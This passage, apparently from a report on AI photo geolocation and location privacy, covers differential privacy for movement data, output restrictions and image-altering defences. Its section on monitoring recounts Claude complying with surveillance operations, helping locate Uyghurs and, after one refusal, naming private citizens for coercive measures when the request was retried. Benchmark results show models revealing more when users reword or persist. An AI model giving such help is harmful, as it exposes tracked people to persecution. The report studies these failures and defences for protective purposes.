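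Search and rescue is the benefit with the least evidence. In 2021, a lost hiker near Los Angeles sent a friend a photograph of his legs above a rocky slope. The sheriff's department published it, an amateur radio operator matched the terrain to satellite images, and rescuers found the hiker. The case shows that a photograph can be enough to locate someone, but a person matched it without AI. The need is also limited, because a working phone can usually report its own position.

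The table shows what would be lost if nobody could get an exact location for one person or one photograph.

| Use | Precision needed | Who needs access | What would be lost if individual-level answers were blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic response | Totals for health zones or municipalities | Health agencies | Very little, since contact tracers mostly ask people |
| Counting displaced people | Totals for districts, within days | Aid agencies and governments | Very little |
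| Transport planning | Trips between zones 1–2 km across | Planners | Little, if the phone company counts trips before blurring |
| Verifying war footage | The exact street or building | Journalists and human-rights investigators | Some speed, since people already confirm the spot |
| Abuse and trafficking images | The exact hotel or building | Police and child-protection analysts | Most of the benefit |
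| Search and rescue | A few hundred metres | Rescuers, sometimes volunteers | A few cases in which the phone gives no position |

### Broad access or vetted access

One argument for letting everyone use precise photo geolocation is that freelancers and volunteers, not only large newsrooms, verify footage. Any vetting scheme would have to decide which of them count as investigators, and it could exclude people who can't get official references, such as an exile documenting abuses by her own government.

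Outsiders also find things that experts miss. Since Trace an Object began, anonymous tips have helped identify 31 victims, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed* (2026). Europol's expert taskforces have contributed to identifying 1,190 since 2014, but the public appeals draw on cold cases, so specialists alone might never have found some of those 31 children.

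Investigators who depend on one company can also lose a tool suddenly. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model that had scored best in Bellingcat's first tests, and the replacement, GPT-5, did worse. It placed one city street in the wrong country, though the old model had named the street. Bellingcat could no longer use the old model (GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*). A vetting scheme would give companies another reason to withdraw access. A stalker could still download an open-weight model, so the restrictions would mostly affect people who follow the rules.

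Supporters of vetted access could reply that the public can help without having access to search tools. Anyone can contribute pictures to TraffickCam, but very few people can run queries. Its operators monitor every query, partly because an aggrieved partner might use the system to find an ex in hiding. Trace an Object shows the public a cropped detail and leaves the rest of the investigation to police. The 31 victims it has helped are therefore a good argument for asking the public for help, but a weaker one for giving everyone a precise search tool.

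Journalists might also lose less than they fear if models named only the city. Models are most useful to them for finding the general area, and much of that help would remain. The nurse's former partner would learn nothing new, because he already knows which city she lives in.

However, vetting does not guarantee good behaviour. The Missouri sheriff who tracked other officers' phones would have passed most checks, and GeoSpy's makers sold access to police after closing it to the public. TraffickCam can monitor every query because it has few users, but monitoring them all would be much harder with thousands of police officers and reporters.

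Vetted access works best when the ability depends on a collection that somebody controls. An outsider cannot run the search without TraffickCam's hotel pictures or a broker's traces, so restricting access to these collections removes the danger and takes little away from the public. Vetted access works less well for general models, because open-weight ones such as Kimi K3 would remain available. Restricting the leading chatbots would inconvenience many honest users and only slow down a determined stalker, though it would probably stop some stalkers who would not look beyond the chatbot already on their phone.

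## Differential privacy for movement data

Most public benefits of movement data require only totals, but the attacks on London's transport counts showed that totals can reveal who is in them. Differential privacy limits how much they reveal. A publisher adds enough random noise that the result would be almost as likely if one person's data were missing. Unlike blurring, this limit holds for everyone in the data and against every attack, including ones not yet invented. But it covers only what the publisher chose to protect, which is often much less than all of a person's movement data.

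### The definition and the unit of privacy

Let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset D into a published result, and let D′ be a neighbouring dataset, which differs from D by one unit of data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy budget, ε, limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with the unit as without it. The limit is about 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 148 times at ε = 5. Suppose an adversary thinks there is an even chance that the data include the nurse. After seeing the result, the adversary's confidence that they do can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. Many systems use a slightly looser version that adds a tiny probability, δ, to the right-hand side.

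The definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as one unit of data. Bouras and colleagues distinguish four choices for movement data. The smallest is a single location point, such as one visit to a clinic. The others are a window of several points, one complete trajectory (such as a day or a trip), and everything one person contributed. Protecting a larger unit takes more noise.

Noise that hides any single visit would hide whether the nurse was at the clinic last Tuesday. It might not hide that she goes every week, because the same small signal recurs. This is why the attack on Milan's phone counts still worked well against such noise. Two publishers can both advertise ε = 1 and offer her very different protection, depending on whether their noise hides single visits or her whole pattern of visits.

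### A noisy count of trips

Suppose 400 people travelled from the nurse's district to the hospital's district last week. The publisher counts each person once, however often they made the trip, so adding or removing the nurse changes the count by at most 1. The publisher then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides.

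*The impact of inter-city mobility on urban welfare* (2021) reports that Google has given researchers weekly trip counts with random noise added for differential privacy, using ε = 0.66 and dropping any noisy count below 100. At that setting, the noise is within 4.5 of zero 95% of the time, so a true count of 400 would probably be published as a figure between 395 and 405, a difference that would hardly matter to a transport planner. Suppose an adversary knew exactly how everyone else had travelled and thought there was a 50% chance that a particular person had made the trip. After seeing the published count, the adversary could be at most 66% sure whether that person had.

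The noise that differential privacy adds to a route's trip count does not grow with the count, so it has little effect on the figures for busy routes but makes those for quiet routes unreliable. This suits planners, who care most about the busiest routes.

Budgets add up when a publisher releases several results about the same person. If the publisher releases the count every day for 30 days, and the nurse makes the trip every day, her total budget is 30 × 0.66 = 19.8. This sum is a worst case, but the repeated releases do weaken her privacy. An adversary who subtracts the other travellers from each day's figure is left with the noise, plus one if she travelled. Averaging over 30 days shrinks the typical error from 2.1 to 0.4, so the adversary would be right about whether she travelled roughly nine times in ten.

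To keep the whole month within a privacy budget of 0.66, the publisher could use only 0.022 per day, which would give a typical error of 64 on a count of 400. A single count for the whole month could use the full 0.66, and its typical error would be 2.1. Each additional pair of districts the nurse travels between also uses up budget, because its count includes her.

### What Google's figures protected

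In April 2020 Google began publishing reports on how visits to shops, parks, stations and workplaces had changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ by one user's data on one day.

Google counts each visit at the country, state and county levels, with privacy budgets of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.22, for a total of 0.44. A person can add to at most four such counts at each level per day, and Google discards any extra ones at random, so visits use at most 1.76. Time at home and presence at work use another 0.44 each. The privacy blogger Ted adds these up to 2.64 per person per day in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*.

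Google also left out areas smaller than 3 square kilometres and percentages with a 5% or greater chance of being wrong by more than ten points. It added noise even to counts of zero, so that a zero would not prove that someone was absent.

The privacy guarantee of a separate Google release, weekly trip counts from 300 million Google Maps users shared for a study of cities, was disputed. The study reported that the data could raise an attacker's certainty that someone was in the dataset from 50%, a random guess, to at most about 66%. Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, pointed out that this holds only if each person contributes one trip. The Atlanta data covered 46,333 pairs of areas with at least 100 travellers each, so one trip per person would require at least 4.6 million people in a city of 5 million.

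Houssiau and colleagues then simulated the attack on real phone records. Their attacker knows everyone's trips and only has to determine whether the counts include the victim's. The attacker was right 70.5% of the time when the victim had made three different trips in the week, and 95.4% of the time at 32 different trips, the number one of the researchers had made in a typical week. Assuming at most 70 different trips a week, they put one person's privacy budget at 70 × 0.66 = 46.2 a week and 2,402 a year.

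The original researchers, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues, accepted in *Reply to* (2022) that the 16% does not apply to the whole dataset. The protected unit was whether one person travelled from one area to another in a particular week, and they agreed that they should have been more specific. They also argued that an attacker with perfect knowledge of everyone's movements is unrealistic, and maintained that the data were "anonymous for all practical purposes".

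The practical risk was probably small, since the counts were weekly, covered areas of about 1.3 square kilometres and left out small flows. But this argument depends on the size of the counts and the weakness of real attackers, and differential privacy is supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

The table compares budgets from Ted's list. The last column simply adds them up for one person over a year of continuous releases.

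| Release | Protected unit | ε per unit | Sum for one person over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google COVID-19 reports | One person's data for one day | 2.64 | 964 |
| Facebook Movement Range Maps | One person's data for one day | 2 | 730 |
| Google Environmental Insights Explorer | One person's data for one week | 2 | 104 |
| Google weekly trip counts | One person's trip between two areas in one week | 0.66 | up to 2,402 |
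| US Census Bureau's OnTheMap | One person in the dataset | 8.6 | 8.6 for one release |

The release with the smallest advertised ε has the largest total ε. Only OnTheMap, which shows where US workers live and work, protects all of a person's data. That is easier for commuting data, because a worker typically contributes one pair of places instead of hundreds of trips. Even so, a budget of ε = 8.6 would formally allow an adversary to go from 50% to 99.98% certainty.

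Such totals are upper limits and do not mean that an attack would succeed. The attack that Houssiau and colleagues simulated, for example, was right 95.4% of the time, whereas a budget of 32 × 0.66 = 21 would allow near-certainty. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, concludes that most deployments use differential privacy in ways that cannot rule out every attack in theory but may still offer a good balance between privacy and usefulness in practice.

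### Adding noise to one person's location

One person can be hidden in a count because it includes many others, but this doesn't work for an app that needs the location of a single phone. Ordinary differential privacy would require the app to receive almost the same answer whether the phone's owner was at home or in another country, which would make the answer useless.

Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, proposed a version in which protection weakens with distance. If K is the procedure that turns a true location into a reported one, then for any two true locations x and x′ and any set Z of reported locations,

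Pr[K(x) ∈ Z] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[K(x′) ∈ Z]

where d is the distance between x and x′, and ε is now a budget per unit of distance. In their main example, ε is ln 4 per 200 metres. Any reported point is then at most four times as likely to come from one place as from another 200 metres away, and at most 16 times as likely as from one 400 metres away. An observer can tell Paris from London but has trouble telling one street from the next.

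The phone reports a point displaced from its true location in a random direction by a random distance r, which has probability density ε²r·e^(−εr). The average distance is 2/ε, or about 290 metres. Three-quarters of reports fall within 390 metres of the true location and 95% within 690 metres.

Some apps can work around the error. To find restaurants within 300 metres of the user, the phone can ask for everything within 990 metres of the false point and discard what is too far away. For restaurants in Paris, Andrés and colleagues estimated that this would add about 318 kilobytes per search. A weather app would not need the extra data.

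If the nurse's weather app used this method, the company could learn only which part of town she was in from one night's report. But her phone is at home every night, and the noise shifts each report in a new random direction, so averaging the reports cancels most of it. The typical error in each direction (north–south or east–west) is √3/ε, about 250 metres. Averaging 100 reports divides it by √100, to about 25 metres, which is accurate enough to pick out her building or one close to it.

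The formal guarantee weakens even faster. After 100 reports the budget is 100ε, so the protection she had between places 200 metres apart now holds only between places 2 metres apart. Andrés and colleagues acknowledge that adding fresh noise to every report is useful only when there are few reports. *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* (2014) tested the approach and found that a service collecting the noisy locations could still work out most users' regular places and what kind of places they were.

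A phone could instead choose one false home and report it every night, so that averaging the reports would not reveal the real one. It would have to do the same for the hospital, the clinic and everywhere else she goes regularly. But a fixed set of false places would still form a distinctive pattern. Her former partner knows roughly where she lives and works, and could look for a trace that keeps returning to within a few hundred metres of both.

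### Three defences tried on YJMob100K

In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi tested whether better safeguards would have protected the Japanese dataset whose city and dates they had recovered. They first added noise to every point using geo-indistinguishability, with the privacy budget set for a radius of 1 kilometre. The noisy data still matched Nagoya better than any other large Japanese city, and errors in locating people's homes grew only to a limited extent.

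Their second method was randomised response. With k squares on the map, each report gives the true square with probability

p = e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise gives one of the other squares at random. At budgets of 2 or less per point, the attack that links people to their home and work squares became much less successful, but estimates of how many people were in each place became badly distorted. At 6 or more, the estimates were good again, and the attack recovered almost to its original success rate.

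The dataset's grid has 200 × 200 = 40,000 squares. By the formula, only about 1% of reports are true at ε = 6, but that can be enough to reveal someone's home. If a person has 500 night-time points, nearly all at home, about five reports will still show the home square. The other 495 will scatter over the 40,000 squares, and three will hardly ever land on the same one, so the most frequent square is almost certainly home. At ε = 2, only one report in about 5,400 is true, so the home square would probably not appear at all, and the data would be mostly noise.

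In the third method, which was deliberately destructive, Mishra and colleagues shuffled the map squares separately for each person. This broke up neighbourhoods and routes but preserved how busy each square was. The correlation with the population map fell to 40%, and homes and workplaces became much harder to find. Nagoya was still ahead of every other city by more than 10%, although the data were by then almost useless.

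Mishra and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot protect detailed traces without severe damage to their usefulness. This is well supported for methods that disguise points one at a time, as the first two methods do, but less certain for methods that protect a whole trace or person. They left out PrivTrace, which generates artificial traces under differential privacy, because it would be too slow on a dataset of this size, and they did not test other synthetic data.

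Hiding Nagoya is also a harsh test for a defence, because any version of the data that planners could use would reveal where a hundred thousand people spend their time. That pattern describes the city as a whole, so the results for homes and workplaces better measure the effect on individuals.

### Training models privately

A mobility model can also be differentially private if the developer adds noise during training. Training improves a model in many small steps. At each step, the software calculates how each example in a batch would change the model. DP-SGD, the standard private method, caps the size of each example's change, adds random noise to the total and tracks how much of the privacy budget has been used. *HRNet* (2024) describes a generator of artificial movement data that uses DP-SGD and stops training by the time the budget runs out.

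Anything computed from a private model, including synthetic traces, keeps the same guarantee. Suppose that, without the nurse's data, one synthetic trace in 10,000 would go from the hospital to her clinic. With a privacy budget of 1 for all her data, training on it could raise that to at most about 2.7 in 10,000. With a budget of 8, the limit is about 3,000 in 10,000, which protects her very little.

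The unit that a guarantee protects matters as much here as it does for counts. *In Search of Lost Utility* (2020) presents DP-Loc, a generator whose guarantee covers one trajectory. Kouam and colleagues cut two weeks of each person's movements into three-day traces, up to four per person. If a developer protected each such trace with a budget of 2, someone with four traces would have a total budget of 8. Kouam and colleagues also found that models most strongly memorise people with regular routines, whose traces repeat one another. A guarantee per trace may therefore give the least protection to the people most at risk of being memorised.

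Private training also makes models less accurate, because the noise that hides one person also hides rare patterns. If only one person goes from the hospital to a certain clinic, a model that protects her properly cannot learn that route. *diffGHOST* (2026), which presents another trajectory generator, describes the noise needed for differential privacy as too high in practice, especially for movement data. Cherigui and colleagues report that practitioners often favour usefulness over privacy because traditional protections reduce accuracy too much for most later uses.

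More training data should reduce the accuracy lost to noise. The noise at each step is meant to hide one capped change, so it matters less when thousands of people's changes push in the same direction. A model trained on millions of traces can therefore tolerate noise that would ruin one trained on 2,000. Google already uses differential privacy to train the next-word prediction models for its Gboard keyboard, with privacy budgets from 0.69 to 10.61 depending on the language, according to Ted. Next-place prediction is similar but harder to do privately, because millions of people use the same common words while only a few use the same side street.

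A developer who only needs to forecast crowds can add noise to the training data instead of adding it during training. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) describes both designs for predicting how many people will be in each part of Paris. One trains an ordinary model on noisy counts, and the other uses DP-SGD to train a model on exact counts. The first also protects people from whoever trains the model, and any number of models can learn from the same noisy counts without further loss of privacy.

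A formal guarantee has a clear advantage over passing a test because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. One failed attack is only weak evidence that the next will fail. For example, the attack that Bouras and colleagues ran on the generator DiffTraj did no better than guessing, yet *diffGHOST* describes DiffTraj as vulnerable to privacy attacks. However, a guarantee is reliable only if its proof is correct, and Bouras and colleagues warn that some published proofs for movement data are wrong.

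### What the guarantee covers in a large model

The case for private training as a protection in large models rests on three premises:

1. The nurse's data can affect the finished model only through training.
2. Private training limits that effect, with everything she contributed as the protected unit.
3. Whatever anyone extracts from the model, by any method, they compute from the model, so the same limit applies.

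If all three premises hold, the model reveals little about her that it would not have revealed without her data. The third premise is a mathematical fact and the strongest part of the argument. It holds even for an open-weight model, which attackers can inspect as closely as they like.

The second premise is realistic for a model trained on location traces, because a developer can group the records by device. It is much harder to satisfy for a general model trained on text and pictures from the web. Facts about the nurse may be spread over her own posts, a colleague's photographs and a hospital newsletter, with no label to show that they concern the same person. A guarantee that treats each document as a unit would not limit the combined effect of these documents.

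Other people's data also weaken the first premise. If the nurse lived with a partner whose phone was also in the dataset, removing her trace would leave his, which would show the same home, the same holidays and perhaps the drive to the clinic. The guarantee limits what her own data add, which might be very little here.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion applies only to training data. It does not limit what a model can infer from the balcony photograph or a list of the nurse's recent movements, because the user supplies these when using the model. Adding noise to the list could hide the details of her movements, but the person trying to find her would have to add it.

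Differential privacy also doesn't prevent someone from using true generalisations to infer things about a person. Andrés and colleagues recall an example in which an adversary already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average, even with differential privacy, reveals Gross's height to the adversary, whether or not she was in the survey. Similarly, a model that has learned from other people when night-shift workers sleep can help anyone who knows the nurse's shifts guess when she will be asleep in her flat.

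Bouras and colleagues add that differential privacy does not protect facts about a whole group in the training data. A model could reveal that people from one small neighbourhood often visit an addiction clinic without revealing who they are. An insurer or police force could use that against everyone in the neighbourhood, including people who never appeared in the data.

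## Restricting what models say about location

Differential privacy does not limit what a chatbot infers from an uploaded photograph, but the company running the chatbot can control its answer. An output restriction is any rule or filter that makes a deployed model refuse to answer a question about location, answer less precisely, or answer only under certain conditions.

### Kinds of restriction

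The simplest restriction is for the model to refuse to locate any photograph. A coarse-answer rule lets it name the country or city but not the street. A context-dependent rule varies the level of detail depending on what the picture shows. With account monitoring, the company leaves answers unrestricted, looks for patterns of misuse, and bans the people responsible. Companies can combine these methods.

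Early research focused on coarse answers. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 conversations in which people discussed a photograph's location with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. They labelled how much each reply revealed, then tested whether other models could moderate such conversations by spotting replies that revealed too much. Models with only written instructions were as good as specially trained ones at spotting a country or city. Spotting the name of a restaurant or building, the detail that would matter most to the nurse, seemed to require training on labelled examples.

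This kind of moderation requires an administrator to choose how much location detail the model may give. That suits an organisation with clear rules, but a public chatbot receives so many kinds of pictures that no single level of detail will suit them all.

### Contextual integrity

Under contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a disclosure is right or wrong depending on the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A patient who tells a nurse about an illness expects her to tell the doctor, but it would be wrong for her to tell the patient's employer.

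Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, apply this idea to photographs. Under a blanket ban, a model only has to recognise a question about location, but under contextual integrity it also has to work out whether the photographer meant to show the place, whether anyone in the picture is recognisable, and what might happen to them if a stranger learned where they were.

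The table shows how each restriction would handle three photographs.

| Restriction | Nurse's selfie on her balcony | Tourist's picture of a famous landmark | Photograph of a protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No location | No location, though many people would recognise the place | No location |
| Coarse answer | Her city | The city | The city, which may identify the march if the date is known |
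| Context-dependent answer | Her city at most | The exact place | No location |
| Monitoring only | Possibly her street | The exact place | The exact place |

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model would not locate a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas because a person was prominent in it, though refusing protected nobody. For a picture of a protest, their annotators thought a model should give no location, to protect the participants, but a model named the Ukrainian parliament in Kyiv. The annotation guidelines call for no location by default when a picture shows a politically sensitive event, an illegal act or a child.

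The selfie is a harder case because a colleague on the way to dinner and the nurse's former partner could send a chatbot the same picture with the same question. Contextual integrity distinguishes the two requests, since the norms depend on who receives the information. But the chatbot has no reliable way to tell the senders apart, and either could invent a reason for asking. Yang and colleagues judge the right answer from the picture alone, which is probably the only workable choice for a public chatbot. This means a journalist checking footage of police violence at a march gets the same refusal as an officer trying to identify the marchers.

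### How often models reveal too much

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, contains 1,200 real photographs selected because they include something sensitive, such as people, a protest or a private space. For each one, annotators chose one of three levels of location detail: no location (or nothing more specific than a continent), the country or city, or the exact place. Two annotators separately labelled 200 of the photographs, and their agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

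The researchers tested 14 models. These are the results for four of them when the question was simply where the photograph was taken:

| Model | Matched the annotators | Revealed too much | Revealed too little | Located photographs that called for no location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
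| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |

The four models matched the annotators about equally often, and choosing a level at random would have matched 33% of the time. But when Claude Sonnet 4 erred, it mostly revealed too little, whereas the others mostly revealed too much. This also made Claude Sonnet 4 less useful, since it placed 10.1% of the photographs within 1 km, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5.

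GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 revealed too much far more often than too little when a face was visible, even though those cases called for more caution. They more often revealed too little when no face was visible. Most of the models also revealed more when a user reworded a question or kept asking.

These rates do not apply to ordinary holiday pictures, because the researchers chose sensitive ones. The models also date from 2025, and comparable figures for their successors do not seem to be public. The leading chatbots do not refuse every such request, since Bellingcat and the Chinese fact-checkers both got precise locations from them in 2026.

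The models' failures are only partly failures to recognise a sensitive picture. GPT-5 picked the right level 64.7% of the time when it chose from a list with guidelines, but only 45.3% of the time when it answered in its own words. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four small open-weight models. A simple predictor that used each model's internal numbers from just before it began to answer picked the right level 54–59% of the time, while the models' answers were at the right level only 28–47% of the time.

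Chen and colleagues used those internal numbers to correct the answers. Their system reduces them to a single score and uses two thresholds to sort it into no location, country or city, or exact place. While the model writes, the system adjusts the internal numbers to push the answer towards withholding if the result is no location, and towards more detail if it is exact place.

With this correction, the model Qwen3.5-4B matched the annotators 58.5% of the time, up from 47.3%. It still gave a location for 54.2% of the photographs where it should have given none, down from 82.7%. Retraining the same model on labelled examples worked better, cutting that share to 29.6%. A fixed written instruction about privacy hardly changed Qwen3.5-4B's results. The instruction made another model, Llama 3.2, more cautious about everything. It revealed too much on fewer photographs, but too little on 40.7%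 of them, up from 20.6%.

### Monitoring and bans

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveillance and profiling of people without their consent, including building dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents. Because the policy forbids a purpose rather than a type of question, enforcing it means working out why someone is asking.

The surveillance operations that Anthropic shut down in 2026 show how difficult it is to restrict what models say about location. In the Syrian case, Claude refused to help the suspected Chinese contractor with covert interrogation or with creating large numbers of fake personas, but it helped locate particular Uyghurs and their businesses. In a case linked to Chinese domestic security, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest. When the user tried again, Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such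 as coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. In a related case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

The refusals seem to have depended on how harmful each request sounded by itself. Much of the work of tracking people consists of requests that sound harmless, such as finding a shop, rather than ones that sound harmful, such as interrogating someone. A company therefore has to look at many requests together to detect tracking, and it may already have answered most of them by the time it recognises the pattern.

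Banned users can also come back. One person running a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Companies can make this harder by sharing what they find. Anthropic discovered a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's own platform. Anthropic has also added classifiers meant to block surveillance misuse, but it gives no figures for how well they work.

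Monitoring works better against operations that make thousands of requests than against the nurse's former partner, who needs one answer about one selfie. Suppose one location question in 10,000 comes from a stalker, and a filter flags 90% of stalkers' questions and 1% of everyone else's. Out of a million questions, it would flag 90 from stalkers and about 10,000 from other people. No company could ban users on the basis of those flags, so only restricting the answer itself would hinder the former partner.

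### Models outside any company's control

People who run an open-weight model on their own equipment can avoid all of these restrictions. They can leave out a correction like Chen and colleagues', and no company sees their questions. This matters because Kimi K3, an open-weight model, can work out where a photograph was taken almost as precisely as some leading closed models.

Restrictions on the main chatbots can still help, because many people who might misuse a location are not very determined. The members of GeoSpy's online community who wanted to find particular women were asking strangers to do it for them. If a chatbot refused, they would need to find a capable open-weight model and hardware to run it on, probably something more powerful than an ordinary laptop. Nobody appears to have measured how many people would give up, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

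Companies can also detect abuse only on services they run. Anthropic could expose the operations in Syria and Mali because the people behind them used Claude. If they had used a downloaded model from the start, no provider would have had a record of their requests. A company that refuses too readily may therefore push serious operators towards systems that nobody monitors. If it answers their requests and monitors them instead, it will help them until it notices the abuse.

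The better balance probably differs between the two kinds of user. Withholding the street for pictures of private homes would hinder a casual stalker and barely inconvenience honest users, while monitoring is more useful against organised surveillance. Pictures of public events are harder to handle, because journalists need to know the street but police forces might misuse that information.

### Altering a photograph before sharing it

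The person who posts a photograph can change the picture itself, and the change stays in place whoever runs the model.

In *GeoShield*, Liu, Jia and colleagues make changes to a picture that are hard to see, altering each pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They cannot look inside commercial models, so they use three versions of CLIP as stand-ins. A vision-language model first writes a description of the picture that leaves out geographical clues, and lists the objects that could reveal the place, such as a television tower. The software then adjusts the pixels in 200 steps, each of which moves CLIP's representation of the picture away from the revealing objects and keeps it close to the neutral description.

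On about 3,000 photographs, mostly from Flickr, the method cut the share that GPT-4o placed within 1 km from 14.4% to 4.0%, and the share for Claude 3.5 from 9.1% to 2.4%. Liu and colleagues had not tuned the pixels against either model, so the protection carried over to models it was not designed for. It was less effective against Gemini 2.5, whose share fell from 18.2% to 10.4%, a reduction of less than half compared with nearly three-quarters for the other two models.

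*Not Where You Think* describes GeoShift, which edits the contents of a picture. Its developers first studied how models reached precise locations. In the photographs that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of their true location, signs were the most common clue, appearing in 69% of them. Climate and vegetation mostly helped with broader guesses.

GeoShift therefore keeps the general scene. A model picks a false location with a similar landscape and plans a few small edits that suggest it, then an image editor makes them. In a photograph of a ship in San Diego, GeoShift renamed the ship, changed "Berkeley" to "Sydney" on a sign and replaced the American flag with an Australian one. It also added a nearly invisible caption naming Sydney.

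The table shows the share of the 525 test photographs that each model placed within 1 km.

| Model trying to locate the photograph | Original photographs | Edits planned by Gemini 3 Flash | Edits planned by Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 3.8% | 9.3% |

Protection planned by one company's model worked against another's, and compressing the edited pictures barely weakened it. An attacker who suspects tampering can locate more of the photographs. Gemini 3 Flash placed 9.0% of the edited photographs within 1 km when a success meant that any of three guesses was right. In 65% of the cases where the defence failed, the model had detected contradictions between the clues and rejected the false ones. Stronger models would probably detect them more often, and the tests did not include the largest models.

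GeoShift would help the nurse less than it did in these tests, where the attacker has only the picture. Her former partner knows her city and would ignore a sign pointing to Australia. She also posts many photographs of the same places. If GeoShift moved each one to a different country, the contradictions would reveal the edits, so the developers suggest moving them all to the same false location. Her friends would also see the false signs. Both versions tested used Google's image editor, so she would have to send the company her original photographs.

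Someone who posts a photograph could instead add a visible notice forbidding geolocation. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GEO-Detective*, the share of photographs for which o3 gave no location rose from 33% to 94%. For an agent built on o3, with extra tools such as reverse image search, it rose from 21% to 84%. With the notice, a model applying contextual integrity no longer has to guess whether the poster wanted others to locate the picture. But the notice spoils the picture, and because it is another output restriction, triggered by the poster, it fails with any model that does not comply.

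Protection has to last as long as the photograph stays online. The nurse can alter a picture only before she posts it, but an adversary can save a copy and try again with every new model. *Not Where You Think* warns that pixel changes tuned to one set of models may become outdated quickly. Removing a clue should last longer, because later models cannot read a sign that is gone. However, when the researchers removed the revealing clues without adding false ones, GPT-5-mini still placed 10.9% of the photographs within 1 km of their true locations, down from 17.0%.
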